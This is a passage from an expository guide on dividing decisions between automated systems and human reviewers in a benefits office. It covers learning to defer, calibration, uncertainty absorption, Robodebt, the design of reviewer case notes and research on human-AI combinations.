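| Band | Claims | System wrong | Reviewer wrong in 3 minutes | Errors avoided |
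|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 500 | 6% | 6% | 0 |
| C | 200 | 20% | 16% | 8 |
| D | 100 | 40% | 40% | 0 |

The office would avoid 8 errors a day, compared with 24 when it does 200 careful reviews of band C. In bands B and D, reviewers would be no better than the system, so 1,800 of the 2,400 minutes would not reduce errors. These error rates for hurried reviews are invented. If three minutes were enough to catch most mistakes, spreading the time would be better.

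### Learning to defer

Bands estimate gain only coarsely. Some claims in band C will suit a reviewer far better than others, and a system could learn from past cases which ones. Machine-learning researchers call this learning to defer, a term from *Predict Responsibly* (2017), by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel.

For each case, their system produces an answer and chooses whether to keep the case or pass it to a person. The researchers train it on past cases for which they know both the right answer and the person's decision. They add up the system's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it passes on, and train the system to make the total as small as possible. The system learns to keep the cases it would decide better than the person and to pass on those the person would decide better.

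The method allows for cases where the person has information that the system lacks. For example, a benefits reviewer can telephone the tenant, and her past decisions will show where that helped, even though the system has no access to the calls. Madras and colleagues also proved that the older approach, which applies the same penalty to every referral, is a special case of theirs. The two are equivalent when the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

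They give the example of a system that is poor at detecting a type of skin cancer that lacks pigment. Under Chow's rule, the system would pass every suspected case to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting that cancer, the patient is better off with the system's uncertain answer. The same reasoning applies to bias. If reviewers tend to wrongly refuse claims from one group of tenants, sending them more of that group's claims will harm the group, however uncertain the system is about those claims.

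Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer with simulated decision-makers, some accurate, some biased and some inconsistent. They found that it could make the combined decisions more accurate and less biased. The simulated people made mistakes according to a program, so the results show that the method can exploit a pattern of human error when one exists.

According to *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed in 2020 that the original training objective was inconsistent, which means that even unlimited data might not lead to the best rule. They proposed a replacement that gave better results, and argued that the system should specialise in the cases it will keep, even if it does worse on those it will pass on. Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick then found that the replacement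 produced unreliable estimates of how often the person would be right.

Alves and colleagues object to training the system to specialise in certain cases because, if half the reviewers are ill, it has to decide other cases that it never learned to handle well. They prefer to train the system on every case and learn the referral rule separately. This is a strong argument for an office whose staffing changes from day to day, since training on every case protects the results when the office is short-staffed.

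### Several reviewers with limited time

If one person is better than her colleagues at everything, a rule that sends each case to the best person will send every case to her. The rule needs a limit on each person's workload, and that limit changes the best assignment.

Suppose two reviewers each have time for one more claim. Anna has a 95 per cent chance of getting claim X right and a 90 per cent chance with claim Y. Ben has a 90 per cent chance with claim X and a 60 per cent chance with claim Y. If claim X arrives first and goes to Anna because she is better at it, Ben gets claim Y, and they can expect 1.55 correct decisions. If Ben takes claim X and Anna takes claim Y, they can expect 1.8. The office has to consider both claims together to find the better assignment.

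Alves and colleagues built a method around this idea. They train one model to estimate the chance that an application is fraudulent and another to estimate the chance that a given analyst will judge a given application correctly. Training the second model requires only one analyst's decision per past case, which is usually all an office has. A solver then assigns a whole batch of applications at once, maximising the expected number of correct decisions within each analyst's daily limit.

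They tested it on synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones. About 1.1 per cent were fraudulent. A screening model flagged suspicious applications, which then went to nine simulated analysts and an automated classifier in roughly equal shares. Under the main weighting of errors, wrongly rejecting an honest applicant counted about one-eighteenth as much as accepting a fraudulent one.

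| Who decides the flagged applications | Cost per 100, fewer flags | Cost per 100, more flags |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: all are rejected | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| The classifier decides all | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| An earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| The method of Alves and colleagues | 3.4 | 3.19 |

The unit of cost is one accepted fraud. Alves and colleagues report an average saving of 8.4 per cent across six combinations of costs and flagging rates, about the same as the margin over the earlier learning-to-defer method. They found a clear advantage in five of the six. In the other, where rejecting honest applicants had a very low cost and the screening model raised fewer flags, their method beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 runs. With the cost of these errors so low, their model of the analysts could not predict which decisions an analyst would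 get right.

Random assignment is a fair comparison because offices commonly distribute flagged cases that way. But the analysts were simulated, as in most of this research. The same group knew of only two suitable public datasets with real people's decisions when it published *FiFAR*, a larger set of 50 simulated analysts (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023). One had 4,374 X-ray images and the other 1,471 tweets. Simulated analysts don't get tired or change how they work when the mix of cases changes. The savings in the fraud experiment are therefore evidence that the assignment method works when its estimates of people are stable, but little evidence of how stable real people are.

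The method could also be unfair to staff. If it sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, her record will look worse than her colleagues'. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, so that managers could compare people on similar work and the system would get fresh data on what each of them does well.

### When nobody knows who is good at what

A new office, or one that has just bought new software, has no past results from which to estimate gain. Wu and colleagues propose learning it during the work. Their program estimates how accurate each person or model is on each kind of case, updates the estimate after every result, and keeps a tally of how far each has gone over its share of the work. For every new case, it subtracts a multiple of the tally from the estimated accuracy and assigns the case to the person or model with the highest score.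 The further a person or model goes over its share, the less likely it is to get the next case.

One experiment divided 2,000 medical scans from one hospital between two image classifiers trained on scans from two other hospitals. When the classifiers had equal shares, the learned assignment got about 23 per cent wrong. It did better than random assignment at every division of the work tested. A benchmark that learned from the test answers in advance and had no workload limits got 16 per cent wrong, so learning during the work and keeping to the limits noticeably increased errors. The method also beat random assignment when one of the two classifiers was a person and the images were noisy photographs.

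The program did not need to experiment deliberately, because everyone had to receive a fixed share of the cases and it therefore kept collecting results on everyone. Assigning cases in batches of 100 worked slightly better than assigning them one at a time, though very large batches delayed the learning. This is some evidence that a benefits office could sort its claims in a batch each morning.

Wu and colleagues assume that the right answer becomes known immediately after each decision. But a benefits office may take a year to learn that it wrongly paid a claim, and may never learn that it wrongly refused one. The program would then learn mostly from old cases of wrongly paid claims.

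### Referral when cases are already waiting

*To Defer or Not to Defer* (2026), by Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, deals with a language model that can answer questions or refer them to a queue of experts. A referral takes up an expert's time and delays everyone behind it. The best rule compares the expected harm from a wrong answer with the expert time and delays a referral would add at that moment, so the threshold for referring a question rises as the queue grows.

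In the benefits office, the threshold under Chow's rule was 2 per cent. Suppose that at three in the afternoon one more referral would delay other claims at a total cost of £40. This raises the cost of the referral to £50 and the threshold to 10 per cent, so band B stays with the system while bands C and D still qualify for review. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right. With the reviewers' actual error rates, a review in band C avoids £60 of loss, which still justifies the £50 cost, but a review in band D avoids only £25, which does not.

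In any office, an automated system can stop referring cases that a person should still check, because it gets feedback only on the cases it refers. If its first few answers on one type of case happen to be correct, it may rate itself as reliable on that type and stop referring those cases. It then gets no more feedback that could correct the rating.

Their remedy is for the program to assume the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably consistent with the results so far. By their formula, with 50,000 questions to handle, the program treats ten correct answers out of ten as an accuracy of only 27 per cent, and 100 out of 100 as 88 per cent. It therefore keeps referring a type of question to experts until it has solid evidence that it can stop. This takes a lot of experts' time early on, which an office would have to plan for.

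Tests on medical and mathematical questions supported both parts of the method. On the medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts answered each referral before the next question arrived, but when they could not keep up, a version that ignored the queue did much worse.

### Checking the probabilities

Every rule so far uses the system's estimate of its chance of error, so the office needs to know whether those estimates are accurate. They are calibrated if they match how often the system is wrong. To check this, the office takes past claims whose right answers it knows, groups them by the chance of error the system gave, and counts how many the system got wrong in each group. Here is an invented check on 1,000 claims.

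| Stated chance of error | Claims | Wrong | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 10% | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 30% |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps between the two rates and gives larger groups more weight. Here it is only 1.5 percentage points, but the whole gap is in the middle group. If the office refers claims above 12 per cent, the system will keep 300 claims that it should pass on. The office should look most closely at the groups near its threshold. It also needs enough claims in each group, because the observed rate in a group of 300 can easily be two points off by chance, and in a group of 30 it can be off by six or seven.

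In the fraud experiment, the classifier's expected calibration error ranged from 1.1 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the costs and the flagging rate. A calibration error of four points could easily reverse the choice between the system and the reviewer in band B, where their error rates differ by one point, but it matters little in band C, where they differ by 12 points.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the single threshold in Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and referrals when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each possible answer. If the benefits system is overconfident mainly when it refuses claims, the office could refer refusals to a person at a lower estimated chance of error than awards.

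A well-calibrated score may still not help the office choose which claims to refer. The system gets 122 of 2,000 claims wrong, so a score that gave every claim a 6.1 per cent chance of error would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not distinguish one claim from another. A badly calibrated score can still rank claims correctly, which is enough to refer the most uncertain ones first. To calculate gain, however, the office has to subtract the reviewer's chance of error from the system's, so it needs accurate probabilities for both.

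Language models add a difficulty because there are several ways to measure their confidence. One is to ask the model how sure it is, but the percentage it gives is generated text like the rest of the answer. Saketos and colleagues mainly measure agreement instead, by asking the model the same question several times and counting how many answers match. They cite earlier research in which agreement tended to go with correctness but did not guarantee it. For example, a model that misreads the rule on childcare the same way every time will give matching but wrong answers.

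For this reason they treat the level of agreement as a label rather than a probability, and learn from reviewed cases how often answers with that label are correct. An office can do the same with a percentage that the model outputs. If claims marked "95 per cent sure" turn out to be right 80 per cent of the time, the office should use 80 per cent as the probability that such a claim is right.

### Claims unlike the past

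A calibration check covers only the kinds of claims in the sample, and a system can be confident and wrong about anything else. A claim can be difficult because it is ambiguous, meaning that similar past claims were sometimes paid and sometimes refused. The training data includes both outcomes, so the system can give a sensible chance of error. A claim can also be difficult because it resembles nothing in the training data. The system still has to place it on one side of the line it has learned between paying and refusing. The claim may fall far from that line simply because it is unusual, and the system will then assign it high confidence without supporting evidence.

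Suppose a new law lets tenants count payments to a shared housing fund as rent. A system that has never processed such payments may classify them as savings, find that a tenant is over the limit and refuse her claim with 99 per cent confidence. If it does, it will make the same mistake for every tenant in the scheme, and none of their claims will appear among the doubtful ones.

The office can check separately for novelty by measuring how far a claim is from the nearest past claims or, more simply, by flagging new forms, new payment types and claims from the first weeks after a rule change. Either method can miss a claim whose details are each ordinary but whose combination is new. Flagged claims should go to a person even when the system's confidence is high.

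The usual case for referral is weaker for new types of claim, because reviewers may also be unfamiliar with them. Nobody yet knows how often the system or the reviewers will get these claims wrong. But a reviewer can ask a colleague or read the new law, and her decisions give the office its first evidence about the new type. The office also needs continuing evidence about familiar types, so it should include every band when it samples claims that the system has settled. If it refers only band C, the system's error rate in band B could rise from 6 to 20 per cent, adding 70 errors a day, without any change in the referral figures.

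### When a fixed rule should override the score

Some decisions should go to a person regardless of their score. The law requires this for certain decisions, and an office may choose it for others, usually because it cannot trust the calculation of gain.

The clearest example in the benefits office is the decision to suspend payment on suspicion of fraud, which comes up about five times a day. The office has few past cases with a known answer, so it can't check the system's calibration on these decisions. Any estimate of the loss is also a guess, so multiplying a large estimate by an untested probability gives a number that should not settle whether the case goes to a person.

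A fixed rule is easiest to justify where these conditions occur together:

- the harm is severe and nobody can reverse it
- errors show late or never, or there are too few cases to measure them
- a reviewer with enough time and information can plausibly do better than the system
- the cases are few enough that reviewing all of them leaves time for the rest

The third condition matters because higher stakes magnify the effect of any difference between the system's error rate and the reviewer's. If the reviewer makes more errors, referral does more harm as the stakes rise. In that case, the office should first give the reviewer more time, a second opinion or the power to collect more evidence. Until it does, it can delay the irreversible step, for example by continuing payment while it investigates.

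The office can at least calculate how many other errors the rule lets through. If each suspension takes an hour to review, five a day take 300 minutes, which is enough time to review 25 claims in band C and avoid 3 errors. If careful review lowers the chance of a wrong suspension by 10 percentage points, the rule prevents one wrong suspension every two days but lets through 6 ordinary errors in that time. Most people would probably accept that exchange when the alternative is an eviction. Managers might extend the rule to every refusal, on the ground that all refusals are serious. If 400 claims a day met that description, reviewing them would take twice the attention budget, and the office would again have to choose among them.

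## Decide what the person is told about a case

Suppose the benefits office refers the 200 claims in band C. A reviewer has twelve minutes for each claim, and the file may run to forty pages, so she needs a summary. She will probably never see what the office leaves out of it, and doubts about the evidence are among the easiest things to leave out.

### Uncertainty absorption

In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) coined the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing conclusions from evidence and passing on the conclusions instead of the evidence. In one of their examples, clerks edit survey questionnaires, settle the unclear answers and add up the results, and the printed tables don't show that any answers were unclear.

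People tend to simplify information where it enters an organisation. Few people in a firm besides the salespeople meet its customers, so most of what it knows about them comes from the salespeople's reports. The more complicated the information and the fewer terms the organisation has for it, the closer to the source someone will simplify it. In a benefits office, someone reduces a tenant's account of how she lives to an entry under "household type" before any reviewer hears of her.

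Organisations could hardly work unless people relied on each other's conclusions, since nobody has time to go through everyone else's evidence. March and Simon argued that departments which depend on each other also need to use the same figures, even doubtful ones. If a car maker's purchasing department and its factory forecast sales separately, purchasing might buy parts for more cars than the factory plans to build. The firm therefore adopts an official forecast, which everyone treats as fact.

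This arrangement gives power to whoever writes the summary. Colleagues can seldom check a report, because they did not see what its author saw. They can ask whether it is consistent with itself and with other reports, and whether its author is usually reliable, but otherwise they have to accept or reject the report as it stands. March and Simon thought that people sometimes use this position deliberately to gain influence. In the benefits office, much of that influence belongs to the people who decided what the software should extract from a file, though they may never have thought of it as influence.

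*A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval* (Huber, 1986), a review of organisational research for the US Army, found plenty of evidence that people change the meaning of what they pass on. Officials exaggerate whatever reflects well on them, and people retelling a message drop details that don't fit and fill in gaps, often without meaning to deceive. The review found very little research on summaries that shorten a message and keep its meaning, so it can't show how often an honest summary misleads. But an honest summary can mislead, as the label "living with family" would for the tenant who pays in childcare.

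### Each decision as a premise for the next

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann gave uncertainty absorption a larger role. Seidl, Lê and Jarzabkowski (2021) explain in *The generative potential of Luhmann's theorizing* that he saw an organisation as a system of decisions that people communicate to each other, and thought uncertainty absorption happens when a later decision takes an earlier one as given. Once a hospital has decided to open a radiology department, the people recruiting its radiologists can concentrate on the candidates without asking again whether enough patients will need X-rays. Taking earlier decisions as given lets an organisation break a task too complex for anyone to handle into a series of manageable decisions.

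Luhmann thought it didn't matter whether people accept the earlier decision because they find it convincing or because they think an objection isn't worth the trouble. The decision doesn't make the demand for X-rays any more certain, but the people whose work comes later have little reason to look into that demand.

Luhmann also had an explanation for why organisations hide the alternatives they rejected. Announcing a decision reveals that another choice was possible. The more seriously a chief executive presents the other strategies, the more her colleagues will wonder whether the question is still open. Luhmann thought people cannot build on a decision while they can see how arbitrary it is, so the organisation has to hide that arbitrariness.

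People can act on a decision whose weak points are on record, at least if they know who may reopen it. Appeal courts in many countries publish dissenting opinions, and lower courts still follow the majority. The argument that people cannot act on such a decision seems too strong, but it does explain why staff rarely volunteer a record of weak points, which invites objections and slows down the next person.

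Software can conceal alternatives more thoroughly than a manager can. *Organized Futures. On the Ambiguity of the Digital Absorption of Uncertainty* argues that the options open to staff shrink to the tabs and buttons on the screen, and that a calculation excludes alternatives altogether. Aal (2025), in *The end user takes the final decision*, also draws on Luhmann. Aal sees some harmful effects of AI as a lasting result of how organisations work, and proposes "reflection loops" to counter some of them.

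### A chain of automated steps

An automated system with several steps absorbs uncertainty at each one. Suppose one program reads a tenant's documents, another decides which payments count as income, and a third applies the rules. The first is right 90 per cent of the time. When it is right, so is the second 90 per cent of the time, and when both are right, so is the third 90 per cent of the time. The chance that all three are right is

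0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73 per cent. But the third program takes the earlier results as given and reports 90 per cent. If the reviewer sees only that figure, she will think the chance of a mistake is 10 per cent when the chance that something went wrong along the way is 27. Longer chains are worse. With ten steps, each right 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all are right is 60 per cent.

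The same figure can also keep claims from her that she should review. Suppose reviewers get 8 per cent of such claims wrong, and the office refers a claim only if review would lower the chance of error by at least 10 percentage points. By the last program's figure, review would lower it from 10 per cent to 8, so the claim stays with the system. By the figure for the whole chain, review would lower it from 27 per cent to 8, so the claim should be referred. For every 100 such claims left with the system, reviewers would have avoided about 19 errors. Good case notes can't prevent these errors, because no reviewer sees the claims.

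Multiplying the figures is correct only if each one is the chance that a program is right when the earlier programs were right. If 90 per cent is instead each program's overall success rate, the chance that all three are right could be anywhere from 70 per cent, if they never fail on the same claim, to 90 per cent, if they always fail together.

A faulty chain can also end in the right decision, since misreading a payslip by £5 seldom changes whether a tenant qualifies. If half the faulty chains did so, the final decision would be right about 86 per cent of the time. Review would then lower the chance of error from about 14 per cent to 8, and under the 10-point rule the claim should stay with the system after all. The office should therefore run its calibration check on the chain's final decisions rather than rely on the multiplication.

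The reviewer also needs to know where the doubt lies, which a single figure does not show. The three steps in one claim might each have a chance of 90 per cent, while those in another have chances of 99, 99 and 74. Both chains come to about 73 per cent, but if she sees the separate figures, she can go straight to the weak step in the second claim. Cohen and Grinberg, in *A Framework for Heuristic Reasoning about Uncertainty*, proposed that a program should keep such information by attaching "endorsements" to its conclusions. An endorsement records reasons for believing or disbelieving a conclusion, with rules for carrying it forward when the program draws further conclusions. They compared this to a bureaucracy in which work moves to the next stage only when an official has endorsed it.

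### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, that demanded money back from people who had received welfare. The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) describes how it worked. A person's benefit depended on her income in each fortnight, but the tax office held income totals for longer periods, often a whole year. When a total did not match what she had told the welfare agency, the agency asked her to confirm or correct it. If she did not reply, or could not supply better records, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights it covered and calculated a debt.

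In an invented example, a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and correctly claims benefits from January to June while earning nothing. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the 26 fortnights of the tax year. The system would therefore calculate that she had failed to declare A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

The annual total was accurate, but many different working patterns could have produced it. The averaging step assumed one of them, and the result was passed on as her income. The letter she received stated an exact debt, with no sign of the uncertainty behind it.

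Staff had sometimes used averaging before the scheme, but they normally spent time trying to obtain payslips, from the employer if necessary. Robodebt left that work to the recipients, which saved staff attention but used up that of people who had much less help with the task. Some had to find records from jobs they had left years earlier. If recipients sent nothing, the estimate stood.

The proposal put to Cabinet for the scheme similarly left out relevant information. In 2014 government lawyers advised that using averages in this way might not be consistent with the law. The Commission found that the proposal mentioned neither income averaging nor a need to change the law, so nothing prompted a minister who relied on it to ask about either.

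In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. When the court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of that.

Some of these people may well have owed money. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, which is partly why people could mistake it for evidence. A confidence score would not have exposed the error, because the software did the division correctly. A label saying that the fortnightly figures were estimates might have exposed it, if someone with the power to stop the letter had read the label.

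The benefits office could make the same mistake on a small scale. If it gives tenants ten days to send a missing payslip and then substitutes an average, it will save its reviewers a lot of work, but nobody will know how many refusals were based on a guess.

### Whether precise answers make organisations less rational

Leonardi and Leavell (2026), in *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous*, describe "artificial certainty" as a problem for experts' authority when organisations use AI in decisions and planning. A form of this could arise in casework, where a reviewer who admits she isn't sure may seem less competent than a system that gives a score to two decimal places.

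Jemielniak (2026), in *The Optimization Trap*, makes the broader claim that AI often makes an organisation's decisions less rational even while its predictions get more accurate. His definition of rationality includes calculation, but also noticing that a case does not fit the usual categories and asking whether the organisation is pursuing the right goal.

He describes four ways AI weakens these abilities. Organisations replace their goals with something they can measure, and staff defer to the automated answer (automation bias). Cases lose the details that made them unusual. People also stop questioning their own assumptions, because a precise answer discourages questions. A colleague can argue with a manager's gut feeling about a job applicant, but is less likely to question a score of 73 out of 100 because it looks like a measurement.

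One of his examples is an American algorithm that chose patients for extra care and used past spending as a measure of need. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. He also cites automated welfare systems that required a fixed address and so failed homeless applicants who clearly qualified.

Przegalińska's *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique* (2026), published in the same journal, accepts that all of these problems are real but rejects the general conclusion. Her main objection is that Jemielniak compares AI with an ideal of human judgement, while people in real organisations also ignore warnings and leave their premises unexamined. She cites research on NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In her view, the spending algorithm shows why designers should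 choose a better measure of need and check more carefully for bias. She also thinks Jemielniak reads Simon selectively, since Simon spent decades on AI research and wanted computers to extend human reasoning. She adds that a formal rule can be easier to inspect and challenge than an official's discretion.

Przegalińska makes the stronger argument about AI in general. A collection of failures cannot show that organisations decide worse with AI than without it, and neither she nor Jemielniak offers a comparison that would settle the question. She calls the question empirical and the evidence mixed.

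Robodebt gives each of them some support. The scheme sent out amounts that looked exact but were based on a guess, as Jemielniak would expect, but it was people who left income averaging out of the Cabinet proposal. The formal rule was also simple enough for anyone who knew about it to criticise.

### What the reviewer's time can pay for

Everyone in that dispute would presumably agree that a reviewer should know how far to trust what she reads. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that expert knowledge is of little practical use to people who don't know how sound it is, and can do harm if it makes them too confident. A very hesitant expert does no better if people accept bolder, less accurate claims instead. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) draws on nearly 400 declassified American intelligence estimates and argues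 that analysts should aim to assess uncertainty, because they often cannot remove it.

Telling the reviewer about doubt takes up her time, and the benefits office can work out how much this must reduce errors to justify the time. In band C, a twelve-minute review lowers the chance of error from 20 per cent to 8, which is one percentage point a minute. If an addition to the case note makes every review a minute longer, it has to lower the reviewers' error rate by at least one more point. Otherwise the office would avoid more errors by leaving it out and reviewing more claims. The times below are invented.

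| Added to the note | Extra time per review | Error rate at which it pays for itself (now 8%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file, to be read in full | 13 minutes | Impossible |
| The chance that the proposed decision is wrong | 5 seconds | 7.9% |
| The reason for the referral | 10 seconds | 7.8% |
| The strongest evidence against the proposal | 1 minute | 7% |
| A link to a source document, if she opens it | 30 seconds | 7.5% |

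Passing on all the evidence would prevent uncertainty absorption, but the office doesn't have enough reviewer time. At 25 minutes a review, the eight reviewers could examine only 96 claims a day. Even if they never made a mistake, they would avoid about 19 errors, fewer than the 24 they avoid now. In practice, they would hurriedly skim each file and summarise it for themselves.

The other additions are easy enough to make that they are worth considering, but the office will find it hard to measure whether they help. It would need more than 20,000 reviews, over a hundred working days' worth, to reliably distinguish an error rate of 7 per cent from one of 8 per cent. So it has to choose partly on the basis of reasoning and other people's experiments.

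**A probability** is better given as a number than as a phrase. In 1951, American intelligence officers wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. But the number adds little for claims that have already reached a reviewer, because the office used it to select them, so most of the claims she sees have a similar one.

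Experiments also suggest that telling people how confident a model is may help only modestly. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had people predict others' incomes with the help of a model. When participants saw the model's confidence, they appropriately relied on it more when its confidence was higher, but their final answers did not become more accurate. The researchers noted that better-placed trust may not be enough, because people also need knowledge that lets them correct the model's errors. A reviewer who can telephone the tenant is more likely to have that knowledge.

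In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to read language models' explanations of their answers to exam and quiz questions and judge how likely the answers were to be right. People overestimated this when they read the models' usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the models' own confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The participants were not professionals reviewing a case file, so the size of the effect may not carry over to that setting. The results are still a reason to keep the system's explanation short and to be suspicious of a well-written argument for the system's conclusion.

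A note giving the reason for a referral, such as "Referred because two payments may not be income", takes a few seconds to read and may save the reviewer several minutes of searching. But the reviewer may then check only those payments, so the note should state the doubtful point without implying that the office has checked everything else.

**Contrary evidence.** The Government of Canada's *Science Shorts 4* explains that the same conclusion can rest on a wide or narrow margin of evidence, and is much less certain when the margin is narrow. A reviewer who sees only the evidence in favour cannot tell how wide the margin is. Contrary evidence may leave her less certain than before, as in Huber's example of a firm that has planned everything around a sales forecast and then learns of a new competitor. Most managers would still want to know about the competitor.

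This addition takes more time than any other except the whole file. A language model that must produce an objection will produce one to almost any decision, including correct ones. The office can reduce this problem by accepting only objections that point to a particular document, and by letting the note state that the system found no objection. If the system misread a payslip, an objection from the same system won't reveal the mistake.

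A link to the source gives the reviewer a way to check a claim, which March and Simon thought recipients of information usually lack. It takes none of her time on claims she doesn't need to check. A link to a bank statement should open at the relevant line, since she is unlikely to search thirty pages for one payment. If there is no source document because the system estimated a figure, the figure has to be marked as an estimate in the note, or she will assume that a document exists.

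### A note for one claim

The office might put this together as follows for one claim in band C. The claim and the income limit are invented. The tenant works irregular hours in a café and receives monthly payments from her brother.

| Part of the note | What it says |
|---|---|
| Question to decide | Do the payments from her brother count as income? |
| Reason for referral | With the payments she is over the limit of £350 a week. Without them she appears to qualify. |
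| In the records | Payslips for 12 weeks, averaging £318. Six monthly payments of £240 from her brother, equal to about £55 a week. |
| Estimated by the system | Her pay in a thirteenth week, for which there is no payslip. The system used £318. |
| Strongest evidence against refusal | In January she sent her brother £1,440, exactly six times £240. He may be repaying a loan. |
| Still unknown | Whether she worked in the thirteenth week. If she earned nothing, she is £1 under the limit even with the payments. |
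| Sources | Links to the 12 payslips, the January transfer and the six payments |
| System's proposal | Refuse: income of £373 a week. About 1 in 4 proposed refusals of this type has been wrong. |

She can read this in about a minute. The proposal comes last so that she reads the evidence first. If the office had sent her only the proposal, she would have seen an income of £373 and a limit of £350, and had nothing to question. With the note, she knows to ask the tenant about the January transfer and the missing week, and one phone call may settle both.

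## Choose the form in which a person takes part

The note on the café worker's claim puts the system's proposal last, but the reviewer can still read it before she makes up her mind. The office could instead hide the proposal until she has entered her own decision. It could also have the system prepare the refusal and ask her only to approve it, or let the system carry on while she watches and steps in if something looks wrong. All four arrangements have a person and a system work on the same case, but they take different amounts of her time and let different mistakes through.

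| Form | Attention it takes | Errors a person can catch | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees the advice, then decides | A full review | Those she notices despite knowing the proposed answer | Cases she decides better than the system, with evidence it lacks |
| She decides, then sees the advice | A full review, plus time for each disagreement | Her own and the system's, unless both make the same one | Serious cases that deserve two separate readings |
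| She approves or rejects a proposed action | Anything from two seconds to a full review | Faults that show in the proposal | Infrequent actions that are hard to undo |
| She watches and can interrupt | Constant watching, or a look when something seems odd | Those that show while stopping still helps | Long tasks made of visible, reversible steps |

The scrutiny behind an approval varies so widely because nobody can tell from a click how much the reviewer read. Approval also directs her attention to what the system did and away from what it left out. If the system overlooked a letter from the tenant's employer, the refusal it drafts will still look complete. Watching the system work hardly applies to an ordinary claim, which is settled in seconds, but it becomes important with AI agents.

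### Whether two do better than one

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested whether people and AI together do better than either alone. They pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared the combination with whichever had done better alone, using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

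| Experiments | Combination against the better of the two (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People did better alone than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI did better alone than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, then, the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone, so using only the stronger one would have been more accurate. The combination did outperform people working alone, by 0.64, so the AI usually helped them.

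The split in the second and third rows matters most for a designer. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with experiments that used the same screens and the same pool of participants for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. If the errors were unrelated, at least one of the two would have been right on about 88 per cent of the reviews and 95 per cent of the birds. Combining them therefore achieved most of the possible benefit with birds but none with reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who know a task well can also tell when to trust the AI, but the experiments did not test this.

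For the benefits office, this supports keeping reviewers out of band A, where the system does better than they do. It also gives some hope that in band C, where reviewers do better, the system's advice could help them get below their 16 errors a day.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the averages. Results varied enormously across experiments. Using the better score as the standard can also make combinations look slightly worse than they are, because that score may partly reflect luck. And in more than 95 per cent of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about other forms. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. They showed a gain of 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be a loss.

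### Why people combine evidence badly

The usual explanation for these losses is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking. A reviewer with this bias accepts a wrong refusal because the system recommended it, or misses a problem because the system did not flag it. But people also make the opposite mistake. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes discount its valid findings, an error he calls automation neglect.

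*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with professional radiologists. Giving them AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves.

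In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call the second mistake correlation neglect. An example shows how it does damage. Suppose half of the tenants with a certain kind of file qualify for benefit. One such tenant's file contains a bank statement showing a payment pattern that is four times as common among tenants who don't qualify as among those who do. The system and the reviewer both read this statement, and each puts the chance that the tenant does not qualify at 80 per cent.

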